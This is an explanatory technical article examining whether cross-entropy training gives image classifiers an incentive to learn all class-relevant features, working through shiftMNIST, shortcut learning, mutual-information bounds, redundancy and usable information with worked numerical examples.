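# Cross-entropy training and the incentive to represent all class-relevant features

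## What it means for a network to represent or use a feature

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct class. These networks can be very accurate and still base their decisions on only a few of the input properties that predict the class.

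*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduces binary shiftMNIST, a variant of the standard handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. Each training image has one added pixel near the left border, whose position identifies the digit. A network can reach zero training error using the pixel alone, which raises the question of whether minimising the loss gives it any reason to learn the digit's shape as well.

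A feature that sufficed in training can be missing in use. When the pixel was absent at test time, networks with no training errors got more than half of the digits wrong. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a shortcut feature gives good results on the training set and on a test set drawn from the same source, but poor results once conditions change. An ordinary accuracy test therefore doesn't reveal the problem. The paper's example is a network that recognises animals by texture. It does well on most photographs but may fail on a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

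### Logits, loss and layers

The last step of a classifier produces one score per class, the logits $o_1, \dots, o_C$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For an input whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to $y$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{o_j} - o_y .$$

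Training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the training set. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is $-\ln 0.67$, about 0.41, if the first class is correct, and $-\ln 0.09$, about 2.41, if the third is.

When the first class is correct, the network in this example already picks it, but its loss is still well above zero. Raising the first logit from 2 to 10 reduces the loss to about 0.0002, and no finite logits make it exactly zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the network stops making mistakes on the training data.

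The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class and the predicted probability itself for every other class. In the example, the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. They depend only on the predicted probabilities and the label, so the same logits give the same slopes whether the network computed those logits from a pixel or from the curve of a handwritten 3.

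The representation $Z$ is the list of activations in whichever layer one studies, and the readout is the final step, usually linear, that turns a representation into logits. The choice of layer matters because a property may be missing from the logits and still present one layer before them. Jacobsen and colleagues frame their argument around the logits, which are only ten numbers for MNIST, whereas many of the relevant experiments examine earlier and much wider layers.

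### How much there is to know about a label

Information theory gives a way to say how much a representation reveals about the label. The entropy of a label $Y$ measures the uncertainty about it before one has seen anything:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a label decided by a fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Conditional entropy, $H(Y|Z)$, is the average uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If $Z$ is a perfect copy of the coin, nothing remains. If $Z$ is a different, unrelated coin, the whole bit remains. If $Z$ reports the coin correctly nine times in ten, whichever way it lands, 0.47 bits remain. Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

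$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z),$$

which comes to 1 bit, 0 bits and 0.53 bits in the three cases.

The mutual information between a feature and the label cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is low for class labels. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. A thousand equally common classes, as in the usual version of the ImageNet photograph collection, have 9.97 bits. In the shiftMNIST training images, the planted pixel determines the label, so the shape of the digit adds no information about the label once the pixel is known.

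Cross-entropy is usually computed with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, which is also the entropy of ten equally likely digits. This match reflects a bound that connects the loss to mutual information, and Jacobsen and colleagues start their argument from that bound.

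### Features, relevant and redundant

A feature here is any property that can be computed from the input, such as colour, shape or a single marked pixel. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) formally defines a feature as a function from inputs to real numbers, for example a score for how furry an image looks. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the label.

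A feature can be relevant to the class without correlating with the label. For example, if the label is +1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. A feature is therefore class-relevant if it predicts the label, either alone or together with other features.

A class-relevant feature $F$ is redundant given another feature $G$ when it adds no information about the label $Y$ once $G$ is known, that is, when the conditional mutual information $I(Y;F|G)$ is zero. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) splits this quantity into the information about the label that $F$ provides and $G$ does not, and the information that $F$ and $G$ provide only in combination. When the total is zero, both parts are zero,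 and $G$ provides all the information about the label that $F$ does.

Two features are often redundant given each other. In shiftMNIST, the shape is redundant given the pixel, and for legible digits the pixel is also redundant given the shape. The definition does not determine which of the two a network will use. Redundancy also depends on the dataset. If the pixel is removed, the shape goes from adding no information to carrying nearly all of the 3.32 bits.

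### Three questions about one feature

"The network represents shape" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

One test of whether a network represents a feature is whether the feature can be decoded from a layer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use the standard method. They freeze a network, record a layer's activations for many images, and train a single linear layer with a softmax to predict the feature from those activations. They keep the decoder simple because a powerful enough one could recover an object's identity from the raw pixels. A linear decoder can fail even when the information is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, gives the retina as the classic case, because its signals contain the identity of the object in view but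 in a format that needs much further processing. A successful decoder can also mislead if the features always occur together. On shiftMNIST's training images, a decoder could predict the shape from a layer that holds only the pixel, so a fair test needs images in which the two vary independently.

To test whether a network's output relies on a feature, one can alter the feature or make it uninformative and see how the output changes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) turn photographs grey to remove colour, smooth them to weaken texture, or cut them into patches and shuffle the patches to disrupt shape, and then measure how much accuracy remains. They distinguish this from the older cue-conflict test, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single image to see which cue the prediction follows. A network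 may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict without depending on it in normal images. However, accuracy does not always reveal that a network uses a feature. If a network uses two redundant features and one is removed, the other may be enough to keep every answer right, and only the change in the logits shows that the removed feature had been contributing.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be sensible, since an optimal classifier may use it too. Hermann and colleagues therefore score a network's reliance on the shortcut relative to that of an optimal classifier for the same data.

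Determining whether training strengthened or weakened a feature requires a comparison with the same network before training, when its weights are still random. This baseline can be high. Hermann and Lampinen rendered shapes in various colours and textures and passed the images through an untrained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Colour was perfectly decodable from its final convolutional layer, so finding colour in the same layer of a trained network would not show what training had done. When they trained networks to classify shape, colour or texture, the target feature became easier to decode unless it was already at the ceiling, while the other two became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

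A toy case shows how far the answers can diverge. Take two classes, +1 and −1, and two features, pixel and shape, both equal to the label on every training image. The network has a hidden layer of two units and a linear readout. Before training, the first unit copies the pixel, and the second matches the shape on 80% of images when pixel and shape vary independently. Here are three networks that training might produce:

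| | Second hidden unit after training | Score | Shape decodable? | Output relies on shape? | Shape compared with the untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | as before | 6 × pixel | on 80% of images | no | unchanged |
| Network 2 | always 0 | 6 × pixel | no better than chance | no | weakened |
| Network 3 | exact copy of shape | 3 × pixel + 3 × shape | on all images | yes | strengthened |

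On every training image, all three networks favour the correct class by a score of 6, giving it a probability of 0.998 and a loss of 0.0025 nats, so training loss cannot distinguish them. Setting the pixel to 0 reduces Networks 1 and 2 to guessing, while Network 3 still gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. A new readout fitted to Network 1's hidden layer would get 80% of images right without the pixel, but no readout from Network 2's hidden layer could do better than guessing.

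Baker and colleagues warn that an internal state can hold relevant, decodable information and still be causally inert, as in Network 1. Philosophers of language models have made a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the network uses that information in the task. By that standard, Network 1 does not represent shape. Many machine-learning papers would say that it does, so it is safer to ask about decodability, reliance and the effect of training separately.

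### Three claims about cross-entropy

Jacobsen and colleagues blame excessive invariance, meaning outputs that stay the same when the true class of the input changes, on what they call narrow learning: classifiers that rely on only a few highly predictive features. They hypothesise that a major reason lies in cross-entropy, which gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input". That sentence can support three claims of increasing strength:

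(a) The best achievable loss does not require every class-relevant feature.

(b) Training therefore fails to learn the features that the loss does not require.

(c) The loss is the main cause of narrow learning.

Claim (a) is about the loss and the data, not how the network is trained, and can be settled mathematically. In the toy case, for example, multiplying the pixel by a larger number, such as 12 or 100 instead of 6, can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes without using the shape.

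Claim (b) is about what training finds, and its "therefore" needs more support. Network 3 uses both features and has exactly the same loss as Network 1, so the lack of an incentive to learn the shape is not an incentive to ignore it. Some losses do include an incentive to ignore information. The information bottleneck, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents alongside cross-entropy, rewards a representation for information about the label and penalizes it for information about the input. Plain cross-entropy has no such penalty. Evidence from trained networks is another reason for caution, since *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) reports that even last-layer representations reflect the structure of the inputs as well as the labels.

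Ilyas and colleagues seem to say the opposite of (b), that classifiers tend to use any available signal that predicts the label. Part of the disagreement comes from the loss in their simplified model, which is linear in the network's score. Under a linear loss, extra weight on a useful feature always helps by the same amount, however confident the network already is. They chose this loss for simplicity and say that more practical losses would serve as well. Cross-entropy, however, flattens as the score for the correct class rises. In the two-class case, raising that score from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38 nats, while raising it from 6 to 7 lowers it by 0.0016. The incentive to add a redundant feature therefore shrinks as the network grows confident, but it stays above zero at any finite score. Whether such a small incentive matters depends on the course of training.

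Claim (c) is stronger than the paper's own claim, which is about "a major reason" rather than the main one. It is a causal claim, so testing it requires changing the loss while keeping the data and architecture fixed. There are other possible causes, including the architecture. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased towards easily extracted features, but that a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. They regard this bias as a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures. If they are right, changing the loss might leave much of the narrowness in place.

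## The argument from mutual information

Jacobsen and colleagues state their claim about cross-entropy more confidently in their conclusion than in their introduction. In the introduction, they offer it as a hypothesis and trace the missing incentive to the fact that cross-entropy "maximizes a bound on the mutual information between labels and representation". In the conclusion, they "find" the loss to be one of the major reasons for excessive invariance. In between, they present some experiments with a changed loss and a few lines of information theory. The information theory proves a narrower result than either version of the claim.

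### From the loss to a bound

Barber and Agakov introduced the bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) as a way to maximise the information that a noisy channel transmits. An encoder turns a source into a signal, and a decoder estimates the source from the signal. Computing the mutual information exactly requires the true probability of each source given the signal, which is usually intractable. Barber and Agakov replaced this probability with an arbitrary decoder and showed that the result never exceeds the true mutual information. In a classifier, the label corresponds to the source, the representation to the signal and the readout to the decoder.

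Write $p(y|z)$ for the true probability of label $y$ among inputs whose representation is $z$, and $q(y|z)$ for the probability that the readout gives. Averaged over the data distribution, the cross-entropy is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y|Z)\right].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(Y|Z)$ inside the average splits the loss in two:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(Y|Z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Y|Z)}{q(Y|Z)}\right] = H(Y|Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|Z)\big)\right].$$

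The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Since $H(Y|Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z)$, rearranging gives

$$H(Y) - L = I(Y;Z) - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|Z)\big)\right] \le I(Y;Z).$$

The label entropy $H(Y)$ is fixed by the data, so lowering the loss $L$ raises $H(Y) - L$, a lower bound on the mutual information between label and representation. The difference between the mutual information and this bound is the average KL divergence.

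In the earlier example, the representation indicates the side of a fair coin correctly nine times in ten, so $I(Y;Z)$ is 0.53 bits. A readout that gives the indicated side a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.47 bits, and the bound equals the mutual information. An overconfident readout that gives 0.99 has a loss of 0.68 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.32 bits although the representation is the same. At 0.9999 the bound is −0.33 bits, which is true but useless, because mutual information cannot be negative.

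### When the bound is tight

The bound is exact when the readout gives the true probability of every label for every value of the representation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) keep the KL term and write the relation as an equality. They then ask when minimising cross-entropy also maximises the mutual information itself, and prove that it does only in a local setting, for inputs near a single example.

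Minimizing cross-entropy can favor a representation that has less mutual information with the label. Suppose the label indicates whether two fair coins match, and the readout is linear. A representation that holds both coins has the full 1 bit of information about the label, but a linear readout can do no better than guess, so the loss is 1 bit. A single unit that agrees with the label 60% of the time has only 0.03 bits of information, yet it lowers the loss to 0.97 bits. This is possible because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the label is to extract.

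Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, separate these effects by splitting the loss further. With $X$ for the input,

$$L = \underbrace{H(Y|X)}_{\text{ambiguity of the input}} + \underbrace{I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)}_{\text{information lost before } Z} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]}_{\text{slack}}.$$

No network can reduce the ambiguity of the input. The layers up to $Z$ determine how much information is lost, and the slack depends on how well the readout uses what remains. Training can lower the loss by reducing the information lost, the slack, or both, and the derivation does not determine how much each contributes.

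No layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it, but it can hold just as much. Jacobsen and colleagues use networks in which every layer is invertible, so one can reconstruct the input exactly from the final layer. The complete final layer therefore has all of $I(Y;X)$ both before and after training, and training can change only how much of that information reaches the logits. For a wide hidden layer, then, the claim that training maximises the mutual information with the label may be empty, because random weights may already achieve the maximum. The argument is stronger for the logits, where Jacobsen and colleagues apply it.

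The derivation also averages over the whole data distribution, while training uses a finite sample. Suppose the input predicts a balanced binary label correctly only nine times in ten. A large network can memorise the label of every training example and bring its training loss close to zero. The difference between $H(Y)$ and the training loss is then about 1 bit, well above the 0.53 bits of information that the input contains about the label. *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points to the same problem in MNIST, where some handwritten 4s look like 9s. Each training label puts all the probability on one digit, so a network with a training loss near zero has learned to do almost the same, even for ambiguous images.

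### What a second feature adds

The step from this bound to "no incentive" goes through the chain rule for mutual information. For two features $A$ and $B$,

$$I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A).$$

The chain rule for mutual information follows directly from the definitions. Learning $A$ lowers the uncertainty about the label from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y|A)$, and then learning $B$ lowers it to $H(Y|A,B)$. The total reduction is the same in either order.

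The chain rule also gives the exact cost of ignoring a feature. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, worked it out for feature selection, the practice of choosing a small set of input variables before fitting a model. If a classifier uses $A$ and discards $B$, its average loss is

$$L = H(Y|A,B) + I(Y;B|A) + \text{slack}.$$

With an ideal readout the slack is zero, so the best loss without $B$ is higher than the best loss with it by exactly $I(Y;B|A)$. In feature selection, a value of zero is useful because it means that one can drop $B$ without raising the loss. Wollstadt and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses this quantity to avoid selecting redundant features. Jacobsen and colleagues worry about a value of zero, because a feature that is unnecessary on the training distribution may be the one that matters after the distribution changes.

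**Full redundancy.** Suppose the label $Y$ is a fair coin flip, and features $A$ and $B$ each determine it. Then $H(Y) = 1$ bit, and knowing $A$ removes all of this uncertainty, so $I(Y;A) = 1$ bit and $I(Y;B|A) = 0$. The same holds with $A$ and $B$ swapped, so a network that uses either feature alone can bring its loss as close to zero as one that uses both.

**Partial redundancy.** Now let $A$ and $B$ each match the label with probability 0.9, and let their errors be independent given the label. Feature $A$ alone gives 0.53 bits, as before. With both features there are two cases:

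- They agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). The side they agree on is then correct with probability $0.81/0.82$, or 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty.
- They disagree 18% of the time. The label is then as likely to be one as the other, which leaves a whole bit.

The average is $0.82 \times 0.095 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.26$ bits, so the features together give about 0.74 bits, and $B$ adds about 0.21 bits once $A$ is known. A network that ignores $B$ therefore has a loss at least 0.21 bits above the minimum. To reach the minimum, a network must rely on both features equally.

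The second feature doesn't improve accuracy. With $A$ alone, the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time. With both features, it is right in the 81% of cases where they agree and are correct, and in another 9% by guessing when they disagree, for the same total of 90%. The second feature improves only the confidence of the predictions. Cross-entropy depends on that confidence, so here it creates an incentive to learn the second feature, which counting errors would not.

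The size of the incentive depends on how good the other feature is. The next table keeps $B$ at 90% and varies $A$, with errors still independent given the label.

| How often $A$ matches the label | Information from $A$ alone (bits) | Added by $B$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

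Whatever the features are, everything that $A$ leaves out can add at most $H(Y|A)$, the uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known, so one excellent feature makes all others nearly redundant. Many middling features together have the same effect. If several features each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors, the first adds 0.53 bits, the second 0.21, the third 0.12 and the fourth 0.06.

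A class label holds little information for features to capture. Yi and colleagues compare the 3.32 bits that an MNIST label can hold with the 6,272 bits that a 784-pixel image could hold if every pixel took one of 256 values at random. Real digits are far less random than that, but they still hold far more information than their labels. A few good features can capture all of the label's information, and adding other features then does not lower the best achievable loss.

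By contrast, the argument gives no reason to expect cross-entropy to neglect features that predict the label only in combination, like the two coins. Once the first coin is known, the second provides a full bit of information about the label. In proving a guarantee for their modified loss, Jacobsen and colleagues assume that a related kind of synergy is absent.

The argument thus applies in full only where features are redundant, as they are by design in binary shiftMNIST. In photographs, where texture, shape and background each predict the class imperfectly, the features may be only roughly redundant, and a network that ignored one of them would usually have a somewhat higher cross-entropy loss.

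### Indifference and penalty

Using a redundant feature doesn't lower the minimum loss but, as the earlier toy networks showed, dropping it doesn't lower the loss either. If the label and two fully redundant features, $A$ and $B$, are coded as +1 or −1, and the score is $w_A A + w_B B$, then the score on every training example equals $w_A + w_B$ times the label. The loss therefore depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 8 and −2 give the same loss as 6 and 0 or 3 and 3, even though the first network counts $B$ as evidence for the wrong class. These networks give different scores only when $A$ and $B$ disagree, which never happens in the data over which the loss is averaged.

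The conclusion needs more care if redundant features sometimes disagree. Suppose $A$ matches the label 90% of the time, and $B$ is a noisy copy of $A$ that agrees with it 90% of the time, whatever the label. All four combinations of $A$ and $B$ occur, and in each the true probability of the label depends only on $A$, so the optimal output is unique and ignores $B$. A network that treated $B$ as independent evidence would count the same evidence twice and have a loss about 0.11 bits above the optimum.

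In this example, a hidden layer could still represent $B$ without raising the loss, as long as the readout gave $B$ no influence on the output. Cross-entropy does not depend on what a representation contains beyond the information needed to predict the label. How the output divides its reliance among redundant features makes no difference to the loss only when every division fits the data equally well, such as when each feature determines the label and the features always occur together.

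Unlike cross-entropy, the information bottleneck objective penalises information about the input. It minimises $I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight on information about the label relative to this penalty. Suppose the input consists of just two features, $A$, which determines a balanced label, and $B$, which matches the label 90% of the time. A representation of $A$ alone holds 1 bit about the input. A representation of both holds 1.47 bits but is no more informative about the label, so its bottleneck objective is 0.47 bits worse. Cross-entropy with an ideal readout is the same for both representations. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that their version of the cross-entropy objective corresponds to the limit of very large $\beta$, where the penalty becomes negligible.

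Something other than the cross-entropy loss can still penalise redundant features. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025), a paper on a loss for learning without labels, describes ordinary practice as a rough form of the information bottleneck. In this description, minimising cross-entropy increases $I(Y;Z)$, while narrow layers and regularisation (extra terms or procedures that discourage complicated solutions) implicitly reduce $I(X;Z)$. If that is right, any pressure to discard redundant features comes from the architecture and the regulariser, and the loss does not oppose it.

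*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) considers tasks in which one stable feature determines the label and a shortcut predicts it less well. The optimal predictor does not depend on the shortcut, yet models trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy still rely on it. An argument about optima cannot explain this reliance, which must arise during training.

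### Other losses with the same optimum

The argument holds for any loss that compares a prediction with a label, not just cross-entropy. For a given input $x$, the expected loss is the average of the losses for each possible label, weighted by the true probabilities $p(y|x)$. The best prediction for $x$ therefore depends only on $p(y|x)$. If $B$ is redundant given $A$, and the two together contain everything the input reveals about the label, then $p(y|x)$ depends only on $A$, so a network that uses only $A$ can make the best prediction for every input.

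Squared error is one such loss. Here it is the squared difference between the network's predicted probability of one of the two classes and the label, coded as 0 or 1. In the fully redundant case, its minimum is zero with either feature. In the partly redundant case, where both features are 90% reliable, the lowest average loss is 0.09 with $A$ alone and 0.055 with both. The error rate is another such loss, and its minimum in the partly redundant case is 10% with or without $B$. Of the three losses, the error rate provides the least reason to learn a second feature.

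The argument from mutual information therefore can't establish that cross-entropy is worse than its usual alternatives. Two losses with the same optimum may lead training to different networks, but the difference would have to come from their gradients away from the optimum. The argument applies to any loss that depends only on predictions and labels. Independence cross-entropy, the remedy proposed by Jacobsen and colleagues, avoids it by adding a term that discourages class information in the part of the representation outside the logits.

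### How later work restated the claim

Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, start from the same bound and use the classifier to estimate mutual information. With $M$ equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is $\log M$, so the mutual information between input and label is $\log M$ minus the lowest achievable loss. They tested this on five overlapping classes of points drawn from known distributions, which let them estimate the true value by sampling. The classifier gave 0.99 nats in one dimension, where sampling gave 1.03, and 1.54 in ten dimensions, where sampling gave 1.60. The maximum for five equally common classes is 1.61.

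When the classes had unequal sizes, the ordinary classifier's estimate in one dimension was 1.11 nats, above the 1.02 obtained by sampling. The estimate is meant to be a lower bound, but it can overshoot here because it uses $\log M$, which is the wrong constant for unequal classes. The label entropy of the mixture is about 1.49 nats, 0.12 below $\log 5$. A version of softmax that weights each class by its frequency lowered the estimate to 0.96.

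A classifier's estimate of mutual information is one number for the input as a whole, and it doesn't depend on which features supplied the information. On the training distribution of binary shiftMNIST, an ideal network that used only the pixel and one that used only the shape would both yield roughly 3.32 bits. A well-trained network therefore may not have taken in everything informative about its input, although the title of their paper, which calls a classifier a "mutual information estimator", could suggest that it has.

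Yi and colleagues prove that cross-entropy training learns the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, and they propose training on mutual information instead. The two quantities add up to the constant $H(Y)$, so a perfect estimate of one gives the other. Their new loss adds a term for the overall frequencies of the labels, and they report gains in test accuracy that can exceed 10%. These results are compatible with this account, because a network that outputs the true $p(y|x)$ also gets those frequencies right. At that optimum, representing a redundant feature still does not lower the loss.

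*FedCova* (2026), which concerns training across many devices with unreliable labels, repeats the decomposition into entropy and KL divergence. It uses this to distinguish cross-entropy, which works directly on the predicted probabilities, from an objective based on mutual information, which concerns how informative the representation is. The example of the two coins and the linear readout shows the same difference.

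*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a review that shares three authors with the original paper, brought the claim to a much wider audience and stated it in a stronger form. It lists the loss function as one of four sources of a network's inductive bias (the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others), along with the architecture, the training data and the optimisation method. It says that cross-entropy "encourages DNNs [deep neural networks] to stop learning once a simple predictor is found".

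The information theory implies neither that learning stops nor that the learned features are simple. The bound gives the best achievable loss but does not describe how training proceeds, and at any finite score the slope of the loss still favours higher confidence. The review also draws a comparison with blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has come to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second cue predicts the food equally well. Blocking depends on which cue the animal learned first, so it is an analogy for the course of training and not for the optimum. Mutual information also does not measure simplicity, since a single pixel and the full outline of a digit count equally if each identifies the class. The review attributes the preference for simple functions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimisation method.

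Elsewhere Geirhos and colleagues describe discriminative learning as "picking any feature that is sufficient" to tell the classes apart in a given dataset, which is much closer to what the argument supports. In their example, images of stars always show the star at the top right or bottom left, and images of moons always show the moon at the top left or bottom right. The images can be classified by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules allow the same minimum loss. A standard fully connected network learned to classify by position, but a convolutional network would by design be unable to do so, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

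## Information measures that count the cost of extracting a feature

In the example of Geirhos and colleagues, shape, position and size all give the same information about whether an image shows a star or a moon. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why a fully connected network learned to classify by position. It cannot even tell a convenient representation from a hopeless one, because it stays the same under any invertible transformation. If $g$ is invertible, anyone who has $g(X)$ can recover $X$, so

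$$I(Y;g(X)) = I(Y;X).$$

The raw pixels carry at least as much information about the label as any layer does, and rearranging them in a fixed scrambled order preserves that information. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image encrypted with a standard cipher. Encryption leaves the image's mutual information with the label unchanged, but the encrypted image would be much harder for a model without the key to learn from.

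In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with a network that is invertible whatever its weights, so it never loses information about its input. They trained it without labels to raise an estimate of the mutual information between the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits. The true mutual information could not change, yet a linear classifier that read the digit from the top half's representation became more accurate during training. Such a classifier gets about 85% of digits right from the raw pixels of the top half. When they instead trained the same architecture to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible, the classifier did significantly worse on the resulting representations than on raw pixels.

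A measure can explain a choice between equally informative features only if it accounts for how hard each one is to extract. It can do this by limiting which models may extract the features or by assigning each model a penalty.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal V$, a chosen set of models that turn an input into a probability for each label. The family might be all linear classifiers, or all networks of a given architecture. It must also include models that ignore the input, so that having an input never makes the best prediction worse. The V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that models $q$ in the family can reach or approach when they have the input $X$:

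$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y|X)\right].$$

Usable information, or V-information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$, is the amount by which access to the input $X$ lowers the best cross-entropy that a family of predictors $\mathcal V$ can achieve on the label $Y$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

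This definition fits classifier training more closely than mutual information does. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of linear readouts from a layer $Z$, including a constant term. The lowest loss that any readout can reach is then $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|Z)$, and the label entropy minus that loss is $I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y)$, with no KL term. Minimising cross-entropy therefore maximises the layer's linearly usable information, but only a lower bound on its mutual information with the labels.

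Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In the earlier example, where the label indicates whether two fair coins match, one coin acts as a secret key and the other as the encrypted label. A linear readout of the coins does no better than chance, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a hidden unit multiplies the coins, coded as +1 and −1, its output equals the label, and the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues make the same point with a message encrypted by RSA, a public-key cipher. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information with anything, but it lets an ordinary language-processing model use the text.

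Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. The usable information that feature $B$ adds once $A$ is available is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(B \to Y\,|\,A) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|A) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|A,B).$$

One study measured how much the layers of language models reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. In ELMo, an early language model, the first layer above the word embeddings added 0.22 bits and the next added 0.20. Subtracting the word's own score from each layer's score gave 0.20 and 0.16, a larger apparent drop, because subtraction also lowers a layer's result when the layer loses information the word already provides.

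With this quantity in place of $I(Y;B|A)$, the argument about incentives also depends on what the network can compute. Let $A$ be the two coins, which together determine the label, and let $B$ be a single mark that matches the label 90% of the time, with errors that do not depend on the coins. The usable information, in bits, is:

| What the readout can compute | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | $B$ added to $A$ | $A$ added to $B$ |
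|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Linear functions and the product of the coins | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

Measured by mutual information, the mark is redundant and the coins are informative. But a linear readout gets all its usable information from the mark and none from the coins, so training creates an incentive to rely on the less reliable feature. The original argument still holds without change for the planted pixel in shiftMNIST. Even a linear readout can use the pixel to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no other feature can add usable information, however easy it is to extract.

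In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar if neither adds usable information about the label to the other. On shiftMNIST's training images, a layer that holds only the pixel and a layer that holds only the digit's shape would be functionally similar in this sense if the readout could use both.

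Real datasets can come close to full redundancy. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured usable information in a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A small language model could use 0.649 bits from the whole tweet and 0.563 bits from a list of its offensive words alone. Given those words, the rest of the tweet added between 0.01 and 0.1 bits. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words the two sentences share provided 0.289 of 0.969 usable bits, so most of the incentive to learn other features remained.

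However, usable information does not favor either feature in shiftMNIST when the model is a deep network. A deep network isn't limited to linear functions of the pixels, and the family of all functions it can compute includes detectors for both the planted pixel and the digit's shape, so both features again provide about 3.32 usable bits. The definition separates features the family can extract from those it can't, but it does not account for how hard the extractable features are to extract.

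Fel and colleagues score a feature's complexity by how late in a network it becomes usable. They trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and decomposed its penultimate layer into 10,000 features, each a direction in the space of activations. They measured the linearly usable information about each feature at successive layers and defined its complexity as 1 minus the average of these values. A colour that is readable from the first layers therefore scores lower than a feature that emerges only at the end. Sky, grass and straight lines were among the simplest features, and whiskers and insect legs were the most complex.

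More complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Fel and colleagues also measured each feature's importance, defined as its average contribution to the logit. After the first of 90 passes through the data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end, simple features contributed most to the model's decisions, and the most important 1% had become simpler, in that earlier layers already made them usable.

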